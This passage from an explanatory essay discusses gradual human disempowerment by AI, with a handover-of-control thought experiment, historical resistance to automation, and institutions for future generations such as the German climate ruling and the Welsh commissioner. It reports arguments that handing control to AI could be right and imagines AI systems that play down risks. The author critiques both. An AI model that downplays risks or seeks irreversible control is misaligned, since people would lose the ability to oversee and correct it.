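Now suppose that each firm's dismissals cause no loss to any of the firms, but drivers and people not yet born lose a combined 10 points. If all ten firms go ahead, they gain 50 points between them and other people lose 100. Even if the advisers described the damage accurately, the firms would still be better off going ahead. They might stop out of decency or because a law forbade the dismissals, but intent alignment gives them no reason to.

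A warning might also go unheard. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a world in which most people prefer AI systems that play down such risks. But it also suggests that people can leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives them time to understand it and use better AI to solve it. Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI for a solution could work, but warns that people may have taken irreversible steps by then. Waiting makes sense for a contract that a ministry can cancel next year, but it is much riskier before the release of a very capable model that anyone can copy.

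### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume almost nobody will fight back as AI spreads and each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. Jedlička's historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Recent strikes by writers have won rules on AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so AI may spread faster in some than in others, and some changes may be reversed. Fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before such AI arrives, a possibility that Jedlička calls "social singularity".

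This usefully corrects any forecast of a smooth decline. If Germany kept human caseworkers while Britain lost them, Britain could learn from Germany how to bring them back. But Jedlička accepts that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and resistance often depends on the influence that AI may take away. Writers and drivers, for instance, can strike effectively while studios and firms need their work. People who want to keep some power over AI therefore have a reason to organise while their work is still needed.

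*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the premise that civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. If that is right, people have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but people would need what is left of it to improve matters.

### Could a handover be right?

Losing control need not always be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, that aligned AI could be better on both counts, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. It compares human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* proposes that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Some people also compare humanity to the European aristocracy,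 which lost much of its power during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats stayed rich, other people gained, and few now think the aristocrats were wronged. On this view, if AI systems can have interests of their own, people may have no right to keep all the power for themselves.

Unlike the aristocrats, who mostly lost power over other people, Mira has no power over the laws that govern her own life. If AI systems did deserve a say, that would be a reason to give people a smaller share, but not to give them none. The comparison with a ten-year-old also counts against a permanent handover, since adults make a child's big decisions only until she grows up. People might be right to let AI decide far more than it does now, provided their successors can reverse that decision.

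### Who could speak for the unborn?

Since future people can't take part in present politics, theorists have proposed constitutional limits, trustees and special offices to protect them. The German Federal Constitutional Court provided some protection of this kind in its climate ruling of March 2021. Young people and others had challenged a law that required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 but didn't specify later cuts in enough detail. The court reasoned that emissions under the law would use up most of Germany's remaining carbon budget by 2030, and that the drastic cuts needed afterwards could restrict almost every kind of freedom, because almost everything people did still caused emissions. The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set further targets. Within months, parliament brought forward the date for climate neutrality from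 2050 to 2045.

The people who sued were alive, so the court could protect their future freedom without solving the non-identity problem. It also held that the constitution requires the state to protect the environment for future generations, but this duty doesn't give people not yet born a right to sue. By analogy, a German teenager might challenge a law that let a ministry dismiss its last capable officials with no plan to replace them, and a court might block the dismissals. But nobody can measure human control the way scientists can estimate a carbon budget. In the climate case, the court also left the 2030 target in place, so a teenager who won might get only a promise of a better plan.

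Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review whether public bodies consider the needs of future generations, and can make recommendations to them. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to meet the aim, and it must publish its response. A Welsh council that wanted to automate all its housing decisions might therefore have to explain publicly how it would bring back human staff. But the commissioner can't veto the plan, and the commissioner's powers don't cover the British department that decides most benefits in Wales. Such offices can also disappear. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but appointed no successor after the term ended in 2006.

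Reserved seats in parliament would give future people's representatives a vote. In the 1990s the political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental groups elect such members. But people living in 2150 could not vote out a member who misjudged what they wanted, and she could not know whether they would prefer AI caseworkers. She could more confidently defend their power to choose, since they would need it whatever they preferred.

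A few seats would seldom be enough to block a bill. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, five of whom represent future people. If everyone votes and a tie defeats a bill, those five can decide the result only when between 46 and 50 of the other 95 members support it. The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed letting a third of all members delay a law that could seriously harm future people until after the next election. This minority could stop a government from rushing through a permanent handover to AI, although the newly elected parliament could still approve it.
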